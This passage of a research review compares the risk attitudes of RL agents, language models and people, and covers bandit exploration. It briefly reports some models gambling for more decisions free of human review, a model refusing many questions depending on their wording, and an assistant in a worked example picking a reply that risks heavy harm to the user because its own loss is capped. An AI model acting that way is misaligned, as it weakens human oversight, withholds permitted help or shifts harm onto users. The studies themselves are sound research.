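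Designers can also choose which kind of uncertainty an agent avoids. A coin flip stays random however often the agent sees it, but uncertainty about how an environment works shrinks with experience. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply exponential utility only to the second kind. Such an agent would be cautious about an unopened box that either always gives a reward of 12 or always gives 0, but not once it knew which box it had. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise shows that the penalty for an uncertain model shrinks as data accumulate. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude that cautious agents tend to explore less, which is a drawback while the caution lasts.

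### Testing agents with different settings

Delétang and colleagues tested whether changing β changes how much average payoff trained agents will give up to avoid risk. They used meta-training, in which an agent with memory plays many short games and learns how to learn within each new one. Every game had twenty rounds and two arms, one with a fixed payoff and one with random payoffs around an average. They trained five agents, with β from −1 to 1, and looked at which arm each chose in the last round for many combinations of payoffs.

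In theory, the agent with β = −1 should treat the random arm as if it paid 0.25 less than its average, and the agent with β = 1 as if it paid 0.25 more. The points at which agents were indifferent shifted in this direction as β rose, but the match was imperfect. Cautious agents chose inconsistently over a wide range of payoffs, which the researchers could not fully explain. The agent with β = 0 was slightly risk averse, and the researchers suspect that noisy exploration during training caused this.

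The same group trained agents to cross a small grid beside water, with a wind that pushed them in a random direction half the time. Cautious agents took the long way round, neutral agents took a middle path, and bold agents took the shortest path, along the water's edge. As expected, the neutral agent received the highest average reward. The most cautious agent spent the least time in the water but sometimes never reached the goal.

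Another way to set β is to change what an agent experiences in training. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a negative β lowered the probability of outcomes the agent valued highly. For a single fair bet of plus or minus 1 and β = −1, the formula cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 12%. The agent still learns to maximize expected reward, but because it learns under worse odds, it remains cautious when it later faces the true ones. A positive β made the valued outcomes more likely in training, and the agents became bold.

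In the tests, agents chose between an urn with a certain payoff and an urn with mixed marbles. When they had to learn the contents by drawing, agents with β at zero or below always started with the certain urn. This looks cautious, but it is also good exploration, because one draw showed exactly what that urn was worth. The researchers trained attitudes to ambiguity in a similar way. Agents trained on unfamiliar marbles with bad payoffs later avoided marbles of a new colour, while agents trained on unfamiliar marbles with good payoffs sought them out.

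### When an agent can run out of resources

An agent with a neutral goal may also act cautiously or boldly because a bad result would end its task. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero. It also can't lose more than it has, so any loss beyond the budget falls on somebody else.

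Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. It chooses each reply from three options. The last column of the table assumes that the assistant has 10 points of goodwill and one reply left.

| Reply | Possible results | Average | Average to the agent with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
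| Very detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the agent picks the very detailed one because it has only 10 points to lose, even when the penalty is 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change its choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead raise the reward for the harmless reply until the agent chooses it.

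If the agent has little goodwill but a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail, because being shut out would mean losing many later rewards. With plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer. The same goal can therefore produce bold, cautious or neutral choices, depending on how much goodwill and time remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define risk aversion here as maximizing the chance of survival rather than disliking variance. Their agents know all the odds and plan perfectly, so the results show the best behavior for a given goal, which a trained agent may not learn.

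### People and agents on the balloon task

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002, is one of the few risk tasks that both people and trained agents have played. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds money, and the player can stop and collect at any time. If the balloon bursts, the player loses the money from that balloon. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026).

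In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019), 23 university students in Beijing each pumped 30 balloons. Every pump earned 10 points, and the balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128. A player who plans to stop after k pumps earns an average of 10 × k × (128 − k)/128 points, which is highest at 64 pumps, with 320 points.

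The students averaged 29 pumps and about 206 points per balloon. This average appears to include balloons that burst early, so the students probably planned to pump somewhat more. They collected their points on 74% of balloons, which implies an average planned stop of about 33 pumps, roughly half of the optimum of 64. Liu and colleagues split the students into a "risk-prone" half, which averaged 39 pumps, and a "risk-averse" half, which averaged 18. Even the risk-prone half stopped well short of the optimum, so the label only means that they were bolder than their classmates.

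Risk aversion alone is unlikely to explain such early stops. If students had known the odds and valued points by the 0.88 exponent from Tversky and Kahneman's study, they would have stopped at about 60. To stop at 33, they would have needed an exponent of about 0.35, which means far stronger risk aversion. Loss aversion could account for part of the difference, since a burst takes away points the player has already built up.

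The students also didn't know the odds. A player who collects at 30 pumps doesn't find out whether the balloon would have lasted to 90, while a player who bursts a balloon at 20 sees the loss at once. Liu and colleagues conclude that the students never explored enough to learn the true odds. Stopping early on this task can therefore reflect dislike of risk, dislike of unknown odds, or a lack of exploration.

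The best number of pumps also depends on the version of the task. The version in *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, uses three balloons with a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of bursting on the first pump. If every burst point is equally likely, as in the Beijing study, the best stopping points are 4, 16 and 64 pumps. An agent that plans 29 pumps would therefore be reckless on the second balloon but cautious on the third.

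In *Analogous neural representations underlying risky decision making in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Price, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared trained agents with 42 neurosurgical patients who played the balloon task in 45 sessions. They sorted both groups by strategy. Bimodal players used two distinct inflation times instead of adjusting smoothly to each kind of balloon, and explorers inflated for longer as the game went on.

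| Strategy | RL agents | Patient sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodal | 55% | 58% |
| Explorer | 15% | 9% |
| Neither | 30% | 33% |

Bimodal players inflated for longest and scored highest in both groups. The close match in percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patients could judge each balloon's risk by its colour, while the agents had no such cue and had to work out the typical size over 50 balloons in a row. The researchers also used different cut-offs to classify the two groups, and only four patient sessions fell into the explorer category. *Strategies and Representations Developed by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu, Smith and Borisyuk, 2025) found that agents became bimodal in a version of the task with less frequent information about rewards, so the task may shape the strategy as much as the player does.

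Very few studies directly compare people with trained RL agents on risk. Price and colleagues come closest, but they compare strategies and do not measure how far from its own optimum each group stopped. Velez's grid experiment used a formula in place of human participants. Neither study shows whether a trained agent would stop earlier or later than a person facing the same balloons with the same information.

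## How the risk attitudes of language models compare with people's

Language models look more cautious than people on some measures of risk and less cautious on others. In three studies from 2026, models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's.

### People and models on the same measures

Fish and colleagues made the largest comparison, using a survey, lotteries and real-life dilemmas. The survey asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to do each of 30 things, such as taking a skydiving class or moving to a distant city. The lotteries offer a choice between a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 and a sure amount from $0 to $10. The 254 people who supplied the dilemmas also rated two AI-written replies to each one, a bolder reply from xAI's Grok 4.20 and a more cautious one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Another 293 people wrote advice on other people's dilemmas.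 All 547 also completed the survey and the lotteries, with a 10% chance of a cash bonus that depended on their lottery choices.

Of the 54 models, 29 were accurate and consistent enough for the main analysis. More capable models tended to be more consistent. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | 29 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, from 1 (cautious) to 7 (bold) | 2.67 (0.31) | 3.03 (0.72) |
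| Small lotteries, where negative means risk averse | −0.018 (0.016) | −0.041 (0.159) |
| Preference for the bolder reply, from −2 to 2 | −1.35 (0.31) | −0.45 (0.96) |

Models were more cautious than people on the survey and preferred the cautious replies more strongly, but they were closer to risk neutral on the lotteries. People's score of −0.041 means they valued the lotteries at about 41 cents less than the average payoff.

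Nearly all of the models' −0.018, which looks like a milder version of the same caution, comes from how the price list works. The 50% lottery pays $5 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between it and a sure $5. A risk-neutral chooser who takes the sure $5 switches between $4 and $5, which gives a certainty equivalent of $4.50 and a score of −0.05. The same chooser scores zero on the other two lotteries, so the average is −0.017. Fourteen of the 29 models had exactly this score, and Fish and colleagues conclude that models often treat such questions as arithmetic problems.

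They conclude that models are slightly more risk averse than people overall, which fits the survey and the dilemmas but not the small lotteries. The lottery comparison is also imperfect, because people chose for themselves with a chance of receiving real money, while models advised a user about a hypothetical offer.

The researchers then raised the stakes to elicit more than a calculation of expected value. They offered models a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, and a 1% chance of $10 million or $1 billion. With these larger prizes, the average certainty equivalent was 32% below the expected value, and individual models ranged from 5% to 51% below it. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a sure $30,000, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble because it pays $100,000 on average. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, recommended the sure payment because the user could not repeat the gamble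 often enough for the average to matter. The researchers could not afford to pay people such prizes, so there are no human results to compare with these.

### Lottery answers and the advice models give

A model's answers to lottery questions poorly predict its advice on real dilemmas. Fish and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to pick the riskier of two written replies, over many pairs. The last column below shows the resulting scores, where zero is the average of the 29 models and higher numbers mean riskier advice.

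| Model | Survey | Large lotteries, relative to expected value | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −13% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −43% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −39% | −0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −40% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.37 | −6% | −0.68 |

Across the 29 models, lottery scores did not predict the advice that models wrote or the advice they preferred. For example, GPT-5.4 mini was almost risk neutral with large lotteries but gave some of the most cautious advice. GPT-4.1 was much more cautious with lotteries but gave the riskiest advice of all the models.

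Survey scores predicted the preferences of both models and people, but more strongly for models. Each extra point on the survey was associated with a shift towards the bolder reply of 0.53 points among models and 0.17 points among people. The survey accounted for 28% of the variation in models' preferences and less than 2% of the variation in people's, which is consistent with the generally weak agreement between human risk measures. People's survey scores did not predict how risky their own written advice was.

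Much of the pattern among models seems to reflect which company made them. The seven Claude models scored at least 2.84 on the survey and had fairly mild preferences for cautious replies, from −0.79 to −1.03. The ten OpenAI models scored 2.37 to 2.89 and had stronger preferences, from −1.27 to −1.84. But among the six Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most cautious survey answers and had the mildest preference for cautious replies. A survey may therefore be more useful for comparing companies than for choosing between two models from the same company.

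Most Claude models were relatively bold on the survey but relatively cautious with large lotteries. On the survey, for example, Opus 5 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at 5 out of 7, as long as it had experienced guides. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey may measure openness to new experiences in these models, while the lotteries measure caution about money.

The AI judge is a weak point in the measure of written advice. Its verdicts matched people's exactly in 66% of cases, compared with 39% for random answers. Two other AI judges ranked the models almost identically, but that shows only that the AI judges agree with one another. The link between models' survey results and their written advice held loosely for five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

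### Whether the user's attitude changes the advice

A model might give riskier advice to people who sound more willing to take risks. Fish and colleagues tested this by collecting three replies from each of the 29 models to each of 508 dilemmas, for a total of 44,196. They estimated how the chance of recommending the riskier option depended on the model's survey score and on the score of the person who wrote the dilemma.

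Each extra point on the model's score raised that chance by 5.1 percentage points. The estimated effect of an extra point on the person's score was 3.2 percentage points, but its standard error was 2.4 points, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A modest effect is still possible, because the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 8. People's scores also vary more than models' scores. At the estimated rates, a difference of one standard deviation would change the chance by 2.3 points among people and 1.6 points among models.

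The models also had only the text of each dilemma, not the users' survey scores. The experiment therefore shows how little they adjusted to clues in ordinary writing. It didn't test what the models would do if users stated their risk tolerance.

### A narrower range than people's

People's survey scores ranged from 1.50 to 5.40, and models' scores from 2.06 to 3.34. Some of this difference in spread comes from measurement, because each person took the survey once, while each model's score is an average of ten repetitions, which removes much of the chance variation. Leaving out the inconsistent models may also have removed some extreme scores. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have to account for over 80% of the variation in people's scores for their true spread to be as narrow as the models'.

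*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with tasks that separate how dangerous a situation seems from how boldly someone acts. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, assigned urgency levels to patients and divided money among investments. They rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their choices into five levels from cautious to aggressive. Comparing choices at the same level of perceived danger distinguishes participants who accept a danger from those who fail to notice it.

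The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. They clustered near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Five of the models ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, but it was the least consistent in its choices. Six models are too few to establish the full range of risk attitudes among available systems.

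In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how much one model varies between runs. Players searched for food at one of nine locations. Locations further forward had larger rewards, but also a higher chance of capture by a predator, which players had to learn from experience. The researchers estimated a risk preference for each player, with higher numbers for bolder players. The estimates averaged 0.65 across 100 runs of Llama-3.3-70B, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and 0.74 across 764 people, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

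The model's spread was a little over half of people's. The model also stayed further back than people, and the predator caught it in 24% of the later solo trials, compared with 33% for people. The two groups earned similar rewards, 11.6 and 11.4 per trial.

Okada and colleagues' result is about repeated runs of one model, while the other two studies compare different models. A narrow range of responses matters in both cases if many people get advice from the same few systems.

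### Newer models and expected value

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared models with one another rather than with people, to see whether the models' risk attitudes persist when the question changes. All the gambles had two equally likely outcomes.

In the simplest test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (play money) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed less regularly across versions of the smaller models, but by GPT-5.6 they were all within half a token of neutrality. Newer models also changed their answers less when the researchers altered the format or the order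 of the options.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends have the same cause. Calculating expected value gives the same answer whatever the format, while a looser judgement can change with it. In support of this, older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

But older models could usually calculate expected value. Two other models classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. Older models more often let details of the scenario override it, while newer models more often ignored the scenario completely. Among choices that followed expected value, the share whose reasoning never mentioned the scenario's details rose from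 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, so this supports the explanation without proving it.

Claude Opus 5 was the main exception and was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system could choose between guaranteed permission to make 14% of its decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. Opus 5 chose the 14%, writing that it did not value independence for its own sake. When the guaranteed share was 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol still took the gamble because it averages 45%.

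Opus 5's choice doesn't necessarily show risk aversion. A model that places no value on more independence could refuse the gamble and still be risk neutral about the things it does value. The same problem affects the pension-fund scenario, in which Opus 5 argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers more than an equal surplus would help them. Its answers were less stable than those of other leading models. When the researchers repeated the token test, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. These figures contradict a passage in which Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "more stable".

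Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. They describe it as extremely risk averse, but the refusals are weak evidence for that. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, which suggests that it was reacting to the wording rather than the risk.

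### Earlier results that disagreed

Findings from 2025 differed on whether models were more or less risk averse than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people in a betting game. Players saw ten boxes in two colours, guessed which colour hid a coin and chose how much to stake. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more risk averse than people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were less so. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30% of what it could, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90%.

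Li and colleagues call the three bolder models risk seeking, but high stakes in this game could also reflect risk neutrality. If a correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong guess loses it, then betting on a colour shared by six of the ten boxes gains 20% of the stake on average. A risk-neutral player would therefore stake as much as possible. The two models with the largest stakes also had the highest scores.

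In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini imitate real survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave the models each person's city, age, gender, education and income, then asked them the same lottery questions the person had answered. Both models were more risk averse than the respondents, although o1-mini was closer to them.

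Differences in the size of the stakes, the wording, the use of role-play or the generation of the model could explain such conflicts. The first three don't explain the split in Li and colleagues' results, because all five models played the same game under the same instructions, but they may explain why results differ between studies.

### Stakes and wording

Higher stakes made most of the leading models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. The share of expected value that Claude Sonnet 5 gave up for certainty rose from 10% to 24%. The share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

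GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore appear risk neutral in a study with $10 prizes and risk averse in one with million-dollar prizes. The leading models resembled Holt and Laury's participants who played for real cash, although the models' prizes were hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from human data, or that training as assistants made them more careful about serious consequences.

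The risk of ending up with nothing may matter as much as the size of the prize. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up an average of 39% of expected value in Fish and colleagues' large lotteries, although three of the five prizes were only $1,000, so stakes can't be the whole explanation. A user who lost one of those lotteries would get nothing, while a user who lost one of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles would still get half the average payoff.

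Language models choose the safe option much less often when the same outcomes are worded as losses instead of gains. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower with loss wording. The same model could therefore be risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, as prospect theory describes for people. In an exploratory comparison with 198 students, the gap was 19 points among those who had read little extra information. But the students always answered the gain questions first, so the order could account for some of their gap.

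Framing also affects the advice that models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and stated the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases across seven models. Most of the changes involved uncertainty and were not direct reversals. Putting the probabilities into a standard form greatly reduced the effect.

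It is still unclear whether the newest models are less sensitive to loss wording, because Chandramouli and Gernand tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models were stable in the token test, which seems to conflict with these results, but that test used only gains. Mikaelson and colleagues expect models to react to loss wording as people do.

### Role-play and model generation

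Role-play can greatly change a model's choices. When Okada and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking persona, its average location in the foraging game was 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2 out of 9, respectively. The personas also made the model's runs vary more than the human players did. But these personas stated a risk attitude directly, while Song and colleagues gave only background details.

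Mikaelson and colleagues tested role-play more directly by asking models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI. Five of nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 tokens and Claude Opus 5's from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. Some models therefore seem to assume that people want less risk, which could make them too cautious when they imitate a survey respondent. This does not fully explain GPT-4o's caution, because it was also more cautious than people in Li and colleagues' game, where it had no person to imitate.

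Model generation is the best-supported explanation for why results differ, at least for lotteries. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people on 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled less often than people, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often, so studies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could reach different conclusions from the same task. The researchers attribute the change partly to a fall in loss aversion. Their estimate of risk aversion did not differ significantly between versions, or between any of the models and people.

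Models that reason before answering also tend to be closer to risk neutrality. The two that staked the most in Li and colleagues' game, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve were risk averse, and the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold.

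That variation between models is enough to change an investment choice. Suppose one fund has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that Qwen3-8B would prefer the second fund and Ministral 3 would prefer the first. Their task described risk with standard deviations instead of odds, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause of the caution.

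The trend towards neutrality also has exceptions. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families. Six of the newer models departed from expected value less often than the older ones, but GLM-5.2 did not, and Llama 4 was more cautious than Llama 3.3 on purely numerical gambles.

The trend in lottery choices also doesn't hold for advice on real dilemmas. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI's full-size models went from cautious to nearly risk-neutral in the token test, but their advice became more cautious on the dilemmas that Fish and colleagues' participants wrote. GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice of the 29 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most cautious.

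## How people and bandit algorithms explore

A person or algorithm that faces the same choice repeatedly has to decide how often to try options that currently look worse. Psychologists take the formulas that bandit algorithms use for this and fit them to people's choices, so in simple tasks they can describe people and algorithms in the same terms.

### Three rules for trying other options

The simplest rule is ε-greedy, which picks at random in a small share ε of rounds and otherwise takes the option with the best average. With ten options and ε at 10%, a terrible option that the algorithm has tried 500 times still gets 1% of rounds through random picks, the same as a promising runner-up that it has tried twice. Regret therefore keeps growing unless ε shrinks, and a shrinking ε can produce emergent risk aversion. Fox and colleagues describe softmax, a more graded rule that picks options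 with higher averages more often. Like ε-greedy, softmax doesn't account for how uncertain each average is.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, such as Haupt and Narayanan's second correction for emergent risk aversion, add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated average and choose the option with the highest total. This is directed exploration, and the rule always makes the same choice when given the same information.

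Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores randomly but takes uncertainty into account. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each option's true average reward. Each round, it draws one value at random from every distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. Draws for an option it has tried often stay close to the estimated average, because the distribution is narrow. A less familiar option has a wider distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its estimated average is lower. As the algorithm gathers results, the distributions narrow and its choices become less random.

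### Two boxes

Suppose a chooser can open box A or box B, and each box's payoffs vary around a fixed average. Before opening either, the chooser expects an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for how far off that guess may be. Single payoffs also vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 10. The Kalman filter, a standard method for learning from noisy data, updates the estimate after each payoff in three steps:

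- Gain = error² / (error² + noise²)
- New estimate = old estimate + gain × (payoff − old estimate)
- New error² = old error² × (1 − gain)

The error is the standard error of the estimate, and the noise is the standard deviation of single payoffs. Both are 10 at the start, so the first gain is 100/200 = 0.5. If the chooser opens box B once and gets 54, the estimate moves halfway from 50 to 54, to 52, and the error falls from 10 to about 7.1. Each later payoff moves the estimate less, because the chooser already knows more. By the tenth try of box A, the gain is 1/11. If those ten payoffs average 58.8, the estimate for box A is 58 and its error is about 3.0.

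A UCB rule can use these errors directly:

Score = estimated mean + φ × standard error

The number φ (phi) sets how much the chooser will pay for information.

| φ | Score of box A | Score of box B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.2 | 54.8 | A |
| 1.4 | 62.2 | 61.9 | A |
| 3.3 | 67.9 | 75.3 | B |

The choice switches at a φ of about 1.48. With a φ of 3.3, the rule soon leaves box B unless the box turns out to be good. If box B keeps returning 52, its score drops to 66.8 after three more openings, and the rule goes back to box A.

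With these estimates and errors, Thompson sampling would open box A in about 78% of rounds. This share would rise to 92% if the chooser had also tried box B ten times and the estimate for box B was still 52. An ε-greedy rule with ε at 10% would open box A 95% of the time in both cases.

The parameter φ differs from an attitude to risk because the bonus depends on how little the chooser knows about a box's average. Even a box whose payoffs vary widely gets almost no bonus once the chooser has opened it thousands of times. A negative φ would describe a chooser who avoids unfamiliar boxes.

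### Fitting the rules to people

To fit such a model to a person, researchers run the Kalman filter on the payoffs the person saw and look for the weights that make their choices most likely. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, combined both kinds of exploration in one formula for the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2:

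P = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference between the two estimates. RU, the relative uncertainty, is the difference between their standard errors, and TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Φ turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The weight w₂ measures directed exploration, and w₃ measures random exploration because dividing by TU makes choices less consistent when both options are uncertain.

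For 31 people playing a two-armed bandit, the average weights were 0.166 for w₁, 0.175 for w₂ and 0.005 for w₃. With this w₁, a person who considered only the estimates would open box A 84% of the time. Including the uncertainty terms lowers that to 61%, because box B is less familiar. The ratio of w₂ to w₁, which corresponds to φ, is about 1.05. Applying these weights to the boxes is only an illustration, since the payoffs in the experiment were less noisy than those of the boxes.

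The w₃ term can strongly affect choices even though w₃ is tiny, because V/TU becomes very large when a person knows the value of both options almost exactly. Some options in this experiment each paid a fixed amount. Suppose a person has tried two of these once each, one pays 2 points more than the other, and the model gives their payoffs a variance of 0.00001 instead of exactly zero. The w₁ term alone would predict a 63% chance that the person chooses the higher-paying one, and adding the w₃ term raises this to over 99%.

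Gershman tested this kind of model in 2018 with 44 people and found that they combined directed and random exploration. According to *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, the model started each option at an estimate of 0 with a variance of 100, and single payoffs had a variance of 10. The first gain was therefore 0.91, meaning that an option's first payoff moved the model's estimate 91% of the way from 0 to that payoff.

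In another study that year, Gershman labelled each option as safe (it always gave the same reward) or risky (its rewards varied). The labels did not show which option was better on average. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, repeated this design with 116 people, who each played 30 games of ten choices. When one option is risky and the other safe, directed exploration should make people favour the risky one even if both seem equally good. When both are risky, random exploration should make people's choices less consistent than when both are safe. Both predictions held, and people chose the better option 73% of the time.

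Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras also compared how well different versions of the formula fitted the choices, using a score that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). The score was 13,493 with the estimates alone, 12,874 after adding relative uncertainty and 12,689 with all three terms. Pure Thompson sampling did far worse, at 17,262. People don't seem to be Thompson samplers, although some of their randomness changes with uncertainty as Thompson sampling predicts.

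A preference for the option marked risky could also reflect risk seeking rather than directed exploration. During a game, an information bonus should shrink as the person learns the option's average and be worth nothing on the last choice, whereas a taste for variable payoffs should last. The model includes the shrinking bonus, and its good fit favours directed exploration. But every game had ten choices, so the design could not show whether the preference disappears when no later choices remain in which to use the information.

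Some biological evidence supports treating directed and random exploration as separate. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, which used the Horizon Task, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras linked variants of two dopamine-related genes to different mixtures of the two kinds. Such genetic links are weaker evidence, particularly because one of the groups had only 27 people.

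People are also unlikely to compute exactly these formulas. According to *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, people mix demanding strategies with shortcuts such as occasional random picks and a bonus for options they have never tried. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026) describes formulas extracted from neural networks trained on a different information-gathering task. These formulas predicted 89 people's choices in a two-armed bandit better than the UCB formula did.

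### Changing how many choices remain

Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task in 2014 to test whether people explore more when they have more chances to use what they learn. Each of 31 students played 320 games with two slot machines, making one free choice in half of the games and six in the other half. The machines' average payoffs differed by 4 to 30 points, and individual payoffs varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 8 points.

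The researchers described the first free choice with two numbers. The information bonus is how many points of expected payoff a person would give up to try the machine they know less about. The decision noise is how loosely their choices follow the payoffs. If one machine's expected payoff is 10 points higher, the standard formula predicts that a person with a noise of 5 picks it 88% of the time, and a person with a noise of 10 picks it 73% of the time.

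The information bonus and the noise both rose in the longer games. With six choices left, students picked the lesser-known machine half the time when its payoffs so far were 8 points lower, so their information bonus was about 8 points. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger bonus in the longer games and 28 had more noise.

Wilson and colleagues also calculated the best possible strategy, which is feasible for a game this small. Like the students' strategy, it has a larger bonus when more choices remain, but the students' bonus was larger than the ideal one. The best strategy has no noise. Wang and Wilson point out that well-tuned randomness can come close to the best possible result and is much easier than working out what each piece of information is worth. So the students' noise might have been a substitute for that calculation, or partly just error.

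"Random exploration" means different things in these studies. In the Horizon Task it is how much more randomly people choose when they have more choices left, and in Gershman's task it is how much more randomly they choose when both options are uncertain. A person could show either without the other, which may be one reason people's exploration scores correlate only weakly across tasks.

Directed exploration also seems to take effort. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, gave 99 people four-armed bandits, sometimes with unlimited time and sometimes with 0.4 seconds per choice. In the rushed rounds, people repeated their previous choice more often, chose uncertain options less and earned slightly less. The difference was clearest when all four options had the same average payoff. People favoured the most variable option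 when they had unlimited time, but chose it less often under time pressure. They also took longer to choose uncertain options, which fits the idea that working with uncertainty is demanding.

### When people avoid uncertainty

In most bandit tasks, exploring means giving up an immediate payoff, which makes it hard to tell whether people dislike uncertainty or want the reward. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy removed this conflict in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Their 194 participants saw four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours, and had to learn which deck at each table held more of a given colour. On every trial they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing for these choices, but each round ended at an unpredictable moment with a test that paid $0.25 per correct answer, so the only reason to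 choose a table was to learn.

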